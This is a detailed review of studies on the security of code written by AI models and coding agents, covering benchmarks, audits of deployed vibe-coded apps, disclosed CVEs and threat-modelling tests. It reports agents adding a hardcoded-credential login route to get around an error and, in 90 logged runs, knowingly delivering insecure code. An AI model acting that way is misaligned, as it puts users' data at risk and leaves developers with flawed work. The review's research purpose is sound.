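Static scanning, the older way to grade a model's code, goes back to *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a 2021 study of GitHub Copilot by Pearce and colleagues. Copilot was an early assistant that completed code as the programmer typed. The researchers gave it unfinished programs that it could complete safely or unsafely, then checked the completions, mostly with a scanner. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, about 40% of the security-relevant completions were vulnerable.

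Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) uses much the same design. Veracode removes part of a function, leaves a comment describing what the missing code should do, and asks a model to fill the gap. The prompt doesn't mention security. The 80 tasks cover four weaknesses in four languages, and Veracode judges the answers with its own scanner.

In the summer 2026 edition of Veracode's tests, 11 models produced code without a detected flaw in 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in the first edition. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and six models scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode has tested more than 100 models over four editions and concludes that security has barely improved.

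The average depends heavily on which weaknesses Veracode chose to test. Models passed 87% of the tasks on weak cryptography and 83% of those on SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection, in which an attacker's text adds false entries to a log. The average would have been about 85% with only the first two weaknesses and about 14% with only the last two.

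Veracode's explanation is similar to the one Wu and colleagues gave for the uneven results in LSCBench. A parameterised query, which keeps data separate from the database command, is the safer choice wherever the data came from, so a model can learn to use one by default. But whether text needs cleaning before it is displayed or logged depends on where it came from, which the single function in the prompt may not show.

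Veracode goes further and calls this an architectural limitation of the models. Its experiment can't establish that, because it doesn't include the information a model would need. An agent in a real project could open the other files and trace where the text came from. The low scores show that models seldom clean text as a precaution when they can't tell where it came from.

Veracode also checks only that the code compiles, not that it works. This could inflate a model's security score, because an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test, as Wu and colleagues note when explaining their own scoring. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found such cases to be extremely rare.

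### IOActive's larger scan

Flood (2026) tested a much wider range of tasks in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a May 2026 study for the security consultancy IOActive. Flood wrote 730 prompts worded like ordinary developer requests, without any security terms, and gave them to 27 systems. Most were bare models, but the systems also included Claude Code, Cursor and the Codex app. The tasks ranged from web applications to mobile apps and configuration files. A set of 72 automatic detectors gave each of the 19,710 samples two points for adequate security controls, one for partial controls and none for an exploitable flaw.

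The report gives three different averages, 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8%. The last matches its ranking of the 27 systems. Applications built around a model did better than the model alone. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 78.7%, against 59.5% for GPT-5.4 alone, and Claude Code scored 63.4%, against 55.9% for Opus 4.6 alone.

Other parts of the ranking are hard to believe as a measure of security. StarCoder2, an open model with 15 billion parameters, beat every bare commercial model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo finished ahead of bare Opus 4.6. Flood concludes that a model's size and reasoning ability have little to do with how secure its code is. Weaker models might also rank well because they write shorter, simpler code, which gives the detectors less to flag, and because the score doesn't depend on whether the code works.

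Some of the most striking percentages also come from very few prompts. Flood reports that 100% of the JavaScript samples in the SQL injection category were vulnerable, but those 27 samples came from a single prompt given to all 27 systems. An overly strict detector, or a prompt that steered every model towards the same mistake, could produce that result. The detectors also rejected all 81 samples of Java cryptography, which came from three prompts. By contrast, Veracode's scanner passed more than 80% of answers on both SQL injection and cryptography across its four languages.

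Flood's result on login and request limits is more convincing because it agrees with the exploit tests. The detectors found no adequate rate limiting in 80 of the 81 samples that needed it, and Ong and Vikati found none in their 12 applications.

Flood also had 20 models answer the same prompts five times. A model's best and worst overall scores typically differed by about seven points. Individual tests were less stable, and 13.8% received full marks in one run and zero in another. A single pass is therefore limited evidence that the same model's code will pass next time.

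### What scans miss and what they flag wrongly

Ong and Vikati's study allows the most direct comparison because it used both methods on the same 12 applications. Two source-code scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, and two tools that look for packages with known flaws reported nothing. Yet each application failed between 1 and 11 of the 25 first-tier tests, including some on access to the administrators' pages and on the checking of signed messages.

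A scanner works best when a flaw has a recognisable form in the code, such as a database command assembled from a visitor's text. Authorisation flaws often have no such form. For example, Ong and Vikati's application had to show users only their own jobs. A function that fetches a job by its number without checking the owner may contain no dangerous code, and the scanner has no information about which users should see which jobs. A test can find the mistake by creating two users, logging in as one and requesting the other's job.

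Static scanners have difficulty detecting logic errors for the same reason. An upload feature that accepts every file type is correct in some applications and a vulnerability in others. A scanner can't distinguish the two cases because the rule that makes the feature wrong is in the prompt, which the scanner doesn't receive.

Scanners can also miss flaws caused by steps running in the wrong order. In html-sanitizer, a tool that recognised the cleaning function would probably treat its output as safe from then on, even though normalisation could make it dangerous again. Some scanners ignore the order in which statements run, including Veracode's, which the company describes as not "flow sensitive".

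The engine is not "path sensitive" either, so it doesn't distinguish between the routes a program can take through its branches. This can cause false alarms. Suppose a program stops if a file name is not on an approved list, and otherwise opens the file. A scanner that ignores the condition may warn that a visitor's text reaches the file system, although only approved names can reach it. Veracode tried to limit such errors by choosing weaknesses that its scanner detects accurately. The scan in SecureVibeBench, which looked for any new problem, produced many false alarms.

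A grader that only matches text can make the opposite mistake and pass vulnerable code, as some of the older tests did before Wu and colleagues replaced them for LSCBench. To check the new tests, they pasted the lines of the real fix into each vulnerable program as comments and required that the program still fail the security tests.

Exploit tests also have gaps. Somebody has to write each attack and get the application running, and Ong and Vikati's tests, for example, left out memory safety and denial of service. Scans take much less work, which let Flood grade nearly 20,000 samples, and they can examine code that doesn't run. But someone still has to confirm a scanner's warnings, whereas a successful exploit demonstrates the flaw.

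### Why the percentages do not share a scale

These studies report percentages that look alike but count different things.

| Study | What the model wrote | What counted as a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vero and colleagues | A whole backend | A working program withstood every exploit | About half of working programs |
| Ong and Vikati | A whole application, over six prompts | The application passed one test of a stated requirement | About 84% of tests |
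| Veracode | The missing part of one function | The scanner found no flaw | 56% of tasks |
| Flood | An answer to one prompt | Detectors awarded up to two points | 59.8% of points |

The table doesn't show that Ong and Vikati's agents wrote safer code than the models in BaxBench, where a single successful exploit disqualifies an application. If a single failed test had done the same in Ong and Vikati's study, the score would have been zero, because none of their 12 applications passed all 25 first-tier tests. That rule would also have been harsh, since the only test that Claude Code's FastAPI versions failed concerned the maximum number of search results on a page.

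The same model's security results can vary widely between studies. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 84.7% in Ong and Vikati's study and 63.4% in Flood's. On Endor Labs' leaderboard, which uses only tasks where a security mistake was made in the past, 13.2% of the working solutions from Opus 4.6, running in Cursor, were secure.

Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by testing one model, Qwen 3.5 35B, in one harness with the same two scores. On new backends similar to those in BaxBench, the model had a FuncPass of 33.7% and a SecPass of 18.5%, so about 55% of its working programs were secure. On features for existing projects, which they prepared by the SusVibes method, FuncPass was 58.3% and SecPass 13.3%, so only about 23% of the working programs were secure. The two sets also differ in languages and weaknesses, so the comparison does not prove that existing projects are inherently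 harder to keep secure.

Comparisons over time are safer within one test design, but trends still differ between designs. Veracode's average rose by one point between its first edition and summer 2026. On Endor Labs' leaderboard, the share of leading agents' working solutions that were secure roughly tripled between February and September. Part of the reason is that Veracode averages whichever models it selects for an edition, including weaker ones, and its latest selection did not include Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The agents on the leaderboard could also read the whole project and had instructions to follow good security practice, unlike a model filling a gap in one function.

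The best result in Veracode's series fell from 72% for GPT-5 Mini in the previous year to 68% for GPT-5.5. On 80 tasks, the difference is about three answers, too few to show a real decline.

Veracode and IOActive both benefit commercially from high failure rates. Veracode sells the scanner it uses to score its tests, and its report ends with an invitation to book a demonstration, though it also sets out the limits of its method in some detail. IOActive sells security assessments, and Flood recommends expert review before anyone deploys several kinds of AI-written code. Flood states that IOActive has published its prompts, generated code and detectors, so an outsider could check whether the rejected JavaScript samples are vulnerable.

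## Deployed applications and disclosed vulnerabilities

The 12 applications that Ong and Vikati tested never had real users. Evidence about software in use comes mainly from audits of public applications and from registers of disclosed vulnerabilities. This evidence covers flaws that no evaluator planned for, but it rarely includes a matching set of programs written without AI. It can therefore show that AI-written code is insecure, but not that people write more secure code.

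### Finding applications that AI wrote

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 publicly accessible web applications written almost entirely by coding agents. To find them, they searched GitHub for traces of two products. Claude Code leaves a configuration folder in a project, and Lovable, a platform that builds applications from a user's description, writes its name into the web page's hidden data. The search returned 74,800 projects. They removed very small and very large projects, tutorials, and projects with almost no documentation, which left 38,078.

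Deng and colleagues then used commit records to estimate how much of each project an agent had written. Many agents sign their commits, for instance with a line naming Claude as co-author. They counted a project as vibe-coded if its first commit was signed and signed commits made up at least 90% of both its commits and its lines of code. This left 9,041 projects, 96% of them web applications. The median project had 8,254 lines of code and 8.4 days between its first and last commit. Of the web applications, 984 had a working public address, and the researchers drew their sample of 200 at random from those.

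A signature shows that an agent made a commit, but not whether a person read it. Deng and colleagues infer from the short development times that people probably reviewed little of the code. This seems plausible, but they did not measure review. The 90% rule excludes projects in which people rewrote much of the agent's work, so the results describe agents working nearly alone.

### Finding and confirming the flaws

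Deng and colleagues also used agents to look for flaws. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex each examined every application twice, with different security instructions each time. These four passes produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and discarding flaws that did not come from an AI commit left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced whether attacker-controlled input could reach the suspect code and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed each remaining candidate separately and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

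The researchers rejected only about 8% of the candidates that the agent had passed. Either the agent was accurate or its reports influenced their judgment. The two reviewers agreed closely, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because both started from the same report.

Two outside security researchers audited 20 of the applications for missed flaws without seeing the results, and found nothing new. Deng and colleagues conclude that their method misses fewer than 15% of flaws. But the sample was 20 applications, so the limit applies to the share of applications in which a human reviewer would find something new, not the share of flaws missed. Human reviewers can also overlook the same flaws as agents. The method found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application.

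### How common and how serious the flaws were

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, with a median of six among those. Deng and colleagues rated 18.5% of the flaws critical and another 47.3% high. One healthcare platform exposed a large volume of customer information because it did not check who was requesting the data. The platform also had a flaw that would have let an attacker run commands on its server and take full control.

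Five types made up almost four-fifths of the flaws.

| Type | What goes wrong | Share of flaws | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | The application doesn't check whether a user may see or change something. | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a command, a database query or a web page. | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | The application doesn't reliably establish who the user is. | 14.8% | 51.5% |
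| Cryptographic failures | Secrets lack proper encryption or end up where others can read them. | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | A setting leaves the application open. | 9.1% | 36.5% |

In the first three, the code fails to enforce a trust boundary. This fits the pattern in LSCBench, where models did worst when the defence depended on an unwritten policy. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a much smaller check with similar results. An automated scan of seven early products found missing authentication checks, secrets written into the code and several kinds of injection, but the paper gives no counts.

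Larger applications had more flaws in total but fewer per line. Those with up to 5,000 lines averaged 0.85 flaws per 1,000 lines, while those with more than 20,000 averaged 0.22. This may be because a larger share of the code in large applications is harmless, such as page layouts. The auditing agents may also have missed a larger share of the flaws in large applications, in which case the true densities would differ less.

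Deng and colleagues did not audit any human-written applications. They list OWASP's industry figures beside their own, but warn readers not to compare the rates directly, because the two datasets cover different software and rely on different detection methods. Broken access control, for example, affected 64% of their sample and 3.74% of applications in OWASP's data.

The gap probably exists partly because the search was so intensive. The audit used 2.85 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or about 14 million per application. It's unclear how many hobby projects by human programmers would get through such an audit with no confirmed flaws. A fair test would run the same audit on applications of similar size and purpose, written by people with similar experience. Some vibe coders could not have built their application without an agent, so for them the alternative might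 be to have no application or to use somebody else's.

### How the flaws got in

Two of the researchers read the vulnerable code, its comments and its commit history, and assigned each flaw to one of eight causes. The table rewords their labels.

| Cause | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A security rule that nobody stated | 658 | A page displayed data from an outside service without making it safe first. |
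| A design meant for a demonstration | 174 | The code "encrypted" login tokens with an encoding that anyone can reverse. |
| Protection added in only some places | 110 | The agent required a key for new routes into the application but left 11 older ones open. |
| A repair that weakened security | 100 | To get round a login error, the agent added a second login route with fixed credentials. |
| A step left to the user | 72 | The application exported database backups, and the user published them on GitHub. |
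| A forgotten task | 50 | A comment said to add password checking later, but the agent never did. |
| An invented technical fact | 13 | The code called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and its error handling hid the failure. |
| An insecure instruction | 9 | The project's instructions told the agent to disguise a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher. |

Most of these examples would pass a functional test. The login route without a password check let legitimate users in, as did the one with fixed credentials. In the encryption example, the application kept running but stored its secrets without effective protection.

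The largest category, "a security rule that nobody stated", has 55.5% of the flaws and is also the vaguest. Most of the users' requests were missing from the public projects, and the researchers acknowledge that they could identify an insecure instruction only when the project preserved it. If a user had told the agent in a private chat to skip a check, the resulting flaw might well have ended up in this category.

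In a follow-up experiment, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent for the same feature in a short, non-expert prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra recreated the flaw in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%), the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna in 39.5%, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol in 26.2%. Runs with identical setups often differed in whether the flaw came back, which suggests that the flaws depended partly on chance.

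An application offers many opportunities for mistakes, so even a fairly low rate of recurrence per flaw can leave most rebuilt applications vulnerable. If six flaws each had an independent 25.7% chance of returning, about 83% of rebuilt applications would contain at least one of them. This is only a rough guide, because the 70 flaws were not a proportional sample and flaws in one application are probably not independent.

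Across all the setups Deng and colleagues tried, agents recreated the original flaw in 434 runs. In 90 of those, according to the logs, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. This suggests that the problem isn't always a gap in knowledge, which is how the paper classifies unstated rules.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities with an AI signature

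Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* examines public security advisories to determine whether AI tools wrote the faulty code. From 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, it lists 78 vulnerabilities that it attributes to AI-generated code, 43 of them of critical or high severity. One was in MyTube, where a visitor who had not logged in could register a passkey and gain administrator access.

The project's own account of its method, on the Vibe Security Radar website, describes a largely automatic process.

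1. Find the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. Trace the history of the repaired lines to find the commits that introduced them.
3. Search those commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
4. Have a language model read the fix and work out the cause, then judge whether the signed commit introduced it.

This process can miss many cases. It needs a public fix, and the project found one for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned. It can't detect a tool that leaves no signature, or code that a programmer copied from a chat window. It also can't cover closed-source software or flaws that nobody has found yet. The html-sanitizer flaw went unnoticed for more than two years, and most agent-written code is newer than that.

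Signatures also distort comparisons between tools. Claude Code appears in eight of the ten most recent entries in the project's list, but it often signs its commits, so the flaws it introduces are unusually easy to trace.

Some attributions may also be wrong. When Chen and colleagues built SecureVibeBench, they similarly traced repaired lines and found 1,632 candidate commits. They then ran a triggering program on the versions before and after each commit, and only 254 candidates passed. Some of the rest may have failed for other reasons, but the drop suggests that line history alone is an unreliable way to find where a flaw began. Vibe Security Radar relies on a language model's judgement for this step and does not describe running the software.

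Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six cases in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. More AI-written code, more signatures or closer scrutiny of a few projects could each explain the rise. Half of the ten most recent entries concern one program, OpenClaw.

Even a complete count would not show whether AI-written code is riskier, because the tracker doesn't measure how much code AI tools wrote. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 advisories with a known fix. That share would suggest AI-written code is riskier if signed AI commits made up 0.1% of the code in which those flaws arose, but much safer if they made up 10%. A proper comparison would also need human-written code of the same age and kind, since people have had less time to find flaws in new code.

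Another drawback of counting CVEs is that one entry can cover many applications. CVE-2025-48757, for example, concerns websites built with Lovable. According to Deng and colleagues, the sites' databases lacked adequate row-level security, the rules that set which records each visitor may read or change. Someone without an account could therefore access other users' data. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. A user testing such a site would have little reason to notice it, because the pages can show each person the right records even when the database would return all of them to anyone who queried it directly.

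### Cloudflare's OAuth library

Vibe coders often lack the expertise to check an agent's work. In contrast, when Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published a library in early 2025, it stated in the documentation that security experts had reviewed every line against the relevant standards. Cloudflare says that Claude helped to write most of the library, but that it is "not 'vibe coded'". Willison (2025) quotes the library's author as estimating that the work took a few days with AI and would have taken weeks or months by hand.

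The library implements OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account on another service without sharing their password.

1. The program sends the user's browser to the server that manages the account. The request names the program and gives a return address.
2. The user approves, and the server sends the browser to the return address with a temporary code.
3. The program exchanges the code for a token that grants access.

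Anyone can write a link containing a return address of their choice, so an attacker can control that address. The server therefore has to compare it with the addresses registered for the program, both when the request arrives and when the program exchanges the code. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*, the official US record, the library made only the second comparison, although the first is much more important. The server has already sent the code by the time of the exchange.

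An attack could work only if the victim had previously approved a program on that server and then visited a malicious website, and if the server approved returning programs automatically. The library leaves automatic approval up to the application built on it, but many applications do it because users dislike approving the same program repeatedly. The attacker could then steal the victim's credentials and impersonate them. Cloudflare rated the flaw medium, at 6.0 out of 10.

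Ordinary use would never have revealed the missing check, because a legitimate program always sends its registered address, and the library then behaves the same with or without the check. To reveal the flaw, a test has to send an unregistered address and confirm that the server refuses it. According to the security company Miggo, the developers added such a test along with the fix.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-4144, affected a backup protection called PKCE. With PKCE, the program generates a secret at the start and must later prove it has that secret, so someone who steals only the temporary code can't use it. OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that an attacker could make the library skip this check. Normal programs supply the proof, so again the flaw would not have shown up in everyday use. Version 0.0.5 fixed both flaws.

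The library's author wrote in the advisory that he was well aware the missing address check was required and had thought about it a lot while designing the library, and that he "knew what he was doing but flubbed it". The review apparently didn't catch the omission either. Comparing each line of code with the standard can confirm that the existing lines are correct, but finding a missing check requires taking each requirement in the standard and looking for the code that enforces it.

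Review did catch other mistakes. A Hacker News user, infinitebattery, quoted a commit message in which a Cloudflare engineer described fixing one of Claude's bugs by hand after several prompts had failed. Neil Madden, who had worked on OAuth software at ForgeRock, examined the project's history in *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*. Partway through the project, Claude introduced a big flaw that the engineer spotted, and Madden thought someone with less experience of cryptography would probably have missed it. Madden still found problems in the published code. According to one reader's summary, they included weak randomness in tokens and overly permissive rules for requests from other websites.

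Madden also offered a rare comparison with code written by people. He wrote that ForgeRock's OAuth software had hundreds of security bugs despite threat modelling, expert review and hundreds of thousands of automated tests on every commit. In a forum reply, he added that those tests predated language models and that the product did much more than OAuth. Hundreds of bugs recorded inside one company are not comparable with two published CVEs in a small, new library. But experienced people clearly make many mistakes with OAuth, and the Cloudflare case is weak evidence that using Claude made the library less secure.

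### Developers with and without an assistant

Experiments can make a fairer comparison by giving the same task to people with and without an assistant. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, by Perry and colleagues, is a well-known early example that first appeared in 2022. It had 47 participants, and the assistant was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model that predates ChatGPT. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: participants with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, but rated their solutions as more secure.

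Later experiments did not consistently replicate that result. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences among 58 people on a C programming task, according to Biolo and colleagues. Asare and colleagues tested 25 people on two memory-safety problems and found that Copilot improved security on the harder one. These studies are small and used early assistants, so they provide little evidence about current agents.

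Biolo and colleagues also cite a study by Sajadi and colleagues that compared models with human developers on more than 20,000 requests to change existing software. It found that Llama 3.3, working without an agent harness, introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers did. This is the clearest result in favour of human code, but Llama 3.3 is far behind current models.

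Users may remain overconfident in AI assistants even as the models change. Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT they had altered to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure way to hash passwords. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt stopped participants from relying too much on the chatbot.

Biolo and colleagues study a different task, repairing code already known to be vulnerable. Each participant gets a program from a real Python project, a description of what it should do, and visible tests for its functions and one known attack. The description doesn't give the type or location of the flaw. When the participant submits a repair, hidden tests try other ways of exploiting the same flaw. A repair that passes the visible functional tests but fails any security test counts as a "fake fix".

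Each participant works on two programs alone and two with an assistant, and the groups swap conditions so that people work on every program both with and without the assistant. In a small study, differences in skill between participants could otherwise hide the assistant's effect.

So far Biolo and colleagues have published only a pilot with eight PhD students, who used OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini and had 20 minutes per program.

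| Result | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed the functional and security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |

Biolo and colleagues expected more fake fixes with the assistant, but the pilot found slightly fewer. The numbers are far too small to support either view. If the assistant made no difference, two fake fixes would fall in the same group almost half the time by chance. The students also said they understood little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved and trusted the assistant's answers with little checking.

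The pilot can't show how people behave when nobody mentions security, because its participants knew that each program contained a vulnerability. The main study will have the same limitation, but it should give more reliable figures. Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 freelance developers, allow 30 minutes per program and offer a choice of three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

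## Whether models identify the threat: exercises and agent logs

A model can produce insecure code because it didn't identify the attack, or because it identified the attack and still wrote code that allows it. Hidden tests and audits usually can't distinguish these failures, since they examine only the finished program. Some researchers have therefore asked models to write a threat model, and others have studied what agents wrote and did while coding.

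### Threat models for cloud deployments

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write threat models for systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform. Its dataset has 100 deployments, from simple web applications to systems spread across several regions. Some contain deliberate mistakes, such as file storage that anyone can open.

A security engineer designed each deployment with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a software engineer checked that the design was feasible. Two security engineers then wrote the reference threat model together. The same Claude model helped turn the design into infrastructure code, which the team deployed to check that it worked. The paper calls the deployments real-world, but they are new designs rather than a sample of systems that companies run.

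Six models each wrote a threat model from the infrastructure code. In some runs they also received three worked examples, code describing the architecture diagram, or both. Munshi and colleagues measured coverage, the share of items in the engineers' reference that also appeared in the model's answer. The table gives results for three models that received the diagram code. Of these, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also received the examples.

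| What the model had to name | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no examples | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE categories | 98.7% | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Categories in the OWASP Top 10, a list of broad risks to web applications | 90.0% | 89.1% | 71.8% |
| AWS services affected | 56.0% | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods | 49.9% | 46.9% | 42.3% |
| CWE types | 39.1% | 37.9% | 27.9% |

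GPT-4.1 had the highest score on all five measures, but when no model had examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on every measure except CWE types. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on a separate measure of how closely the overall meaning of the model's text matches that of the reference. Adding the examples cut the STRIDE coverage of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest of the six models, from 57.6% to 19.6%.

Coverage falls as the categories become more specific. STRIDE has only six categories, and most sizeable cloud systems probably face threats in nearly all of them. Coverage also doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a model could get full coverage by listing all six every time. A score of 98.7% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 understood the deployments.

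The CWE result is more informative, because CWE has hundreds of types and a model can't list them all. But it probably understates what the models found, because many types overlap and a model gets no credit for describing the right flaw under a neighbouring number. All six models are also well over a year old.

### Sorting threats that someone has already named

In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) gave five models the names of six known threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories each one belongs to. The models did not have to find the threats themselves. The reference answers came from the research group's earlier survey of 5G security. A threat can belong to several categories, so the test consists of 36 yes-or-no decisions.

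The four kinds of prompt came with or without examples, and with or without internet search. Average accuracy rose from 63% with neither to 71% with both. The best model averaged 72% across all four.

These scores are close to what a model could get without reading the question. The answer key has 14 yeses and 22 noes, so answering "no" every time would give an accuracy of 61%. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy also report F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's yeses that are correct) with recall (the share of the key's yeses that the model found). Average F1 was 52% without examples or search and about 62% with both, compared with 56% for answering "yes" every time.

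Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the answer key. One threat is an attacker impersonating the AMF, the part of a 5G network that handles phones joining it. Every model called this spoofing, which fits STRIDE's definition, but the key lists only information disclosure. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy explain that they classified the threat from the viewpoint of the phone's owner, whose data the attacker obtains, and acknowledge that their classification "may not be unique".

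A more informative weakness is that almost all the models classified eavesdropping only as information disclosure. The answer key also includes spoofing and tampering, because an attacker who has recorded traffic may be able to replay it. Attacks often happen in stages like these, so a threat model that covers only the first stage could leave out the defence against the second.

Examples in the prompt helped most on a threat where an attacker forces a phone to use weaker security settings. With the examples, all five models classified it perfectly without searching the internet. But one example was the same kind of attack on another part of the network and had the same answer, so the models may have copied that answer.

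Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, repeated the exercise with eight small open models of one to eight billion parameters. Four had extra training on telecommunications or security texts. They tested 52 configurations, combining the models with different prompts and ways of generating answers. The main score was F1, reduced in proportion to the share of unusable answers, such as empty replies or invented categories.

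The best configuration, which used the general model Llama 3.1 8B with examples in the prompt, scored 68.75%. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on security texts, reached 64.71% at best. The models trained on telecommunications texts had mixed results too. Only eight of the 52 configurations beat the 56% that a model would get by always answering "yes".

This is a poor result given that the prompts gave away part of the answer. Unlike those in the first study, they included a description of each threat. The description of eavesdropping contained the full reference answer: information disclosure, with spoofing and tampering as possible results of replayed traffic. Pourhanifeh and colleagues also found that no model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty.

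Models this small are far behind the ones in current coding agents, so the result is weak evidence of how those would perform. Both studies also use the same six threats and answer key, so a disputed answer affects both. More importantly, sorting is the easier part of threat modelling. The models were given threats that someone had already found, such as an attacker replaying traffic or impersonating the AMF. A model that sorted all six correctly might still miss every one of them in an unfamiliar design.

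### Known flaws as an answer key

Another drawback of a reference written by experts is that it can omit real threats. Whether a model identifies those threats has no effect on its coverage score. Adamov and colleagues propose testing threat models on practice applications deliberately built with flaws, so that every item on the answer key is a weakness known to exist.

The evaluation used AzureGoat, a cloud system with seven listed flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application with 63. It compared ThreMoLIA, which the researchers developed and which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which works from a fixed library of threats. Each tool received a diagram of the architecture and a diagram of how data flows through the system, but not the list of known flaws. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat in the output described the flaw or the condition that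 makes it exploitable.

| Application | Tool and input | Flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, basic input | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some project documentation | 54 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the two documented versions combined | 58 of 63 |
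| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten VulnBank flaws that involve the AI customer-support feature, but ThreMoLIA's advantage doesn't depend on them. Of the other 53 flaws, Microsoft's tool covered 35 (66%) and the combined ThreMoLIA result covered 48 (91%).

Both applications are public, so they may have been in GPT-5's training data. Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise an application from its structure. The expert also had to judge whether a loosely worded threat matched a specific flaw.

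The coverage score again has no penalty for extra threats. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat with no matching flaw can still be valid, because there is no limit to the number of valid threats. That is reasonable, but the score therefore favours long lists, and combining two lists never lowers it. A developer working through the output would also want to know how many of the threats deserve attention.

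The method can show whether a tool recognises common flaws from a system's overall design. Practice applications mostly contain flaws their makers want students to learn about. A mistake like the one in html-sanitizer would probably not be visible in a diagram.

### Choosing the weakness before writing the code

Threat modelling is the whole task in these exercises, whereas a coding agent has to think of threats while working on something else. Zhao and colleagues measured this directly in an additional experiment with SusVibes, using SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. They prompted the agent to read a list of the CWE types in the benchmark, choose those most relevant to the task and save its choices in a file before changing any code. They also instructed it to guard against the chosen types as it wrote.

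The agent chose an average of 7.2 types per task, although only about 1.1 applied. Its recall, the share of applicable types that it chose, was 0.667 when the solution was secure and 0.561 when the solution worked but was insecure.

Precision was about 11% for the secure solutions and 9% for the insecure ones. An agent that makes 7.2 choices when 1.1 are correct can't score much above 15%, so these figures are better than they look. Recall was also far better than chance, since choosing 7.2 of the benchmark's 79 types at random would include the right one only about 9% of the time.

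The recall of 0.561 for insecure solutions is more revealing. Because more than 90% of the tasks have a single correct type, it means that in over half of these cases the agent named the right kind of weakness but still wrote the flaw. Forgetting that a type of attack exists can't explain those failures. However, seven choices make a correct match more likely, and an agent that lists cross-site scripting among seven possibilities may have no idea where in the code it could occur.

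Zhao and colleagues conclude that identifying the right type helps an agent write secure code, but their numbers only slightly support this. About 27 solutions were secure and 66 worked but were insecure, so the two recall figures correspond to roughly 18 of 27 and 37 of 66. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Even if the gap is real, the reason may be that some tasks have an obvious weakness that is also easy to avoid.

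### From a category to a concrete attack

Wang and colleagues saw a similar gap between naming a weakness and avoiding it. For their training method, they prepared security hints at four levels of detail, each including the ones before it. The first named the type of weakness. The second added where the trust boundary lay and what had to remain true there. The third suggested how to check the code, and the fourth gave specific attack inputs and the correct response to each.

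The first level of hints barely improved security, while the fourth improved it much more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is turning a known category into a concrete threat against the code at hand. This fits the SusVibes result, but the fourth level includes much more than a threat. GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the hints after seeing the hidden security tests, so a model that received the full version knew roughly what it had to pass. It is therefore unclear from the improvement which of the added details the model had been missing.

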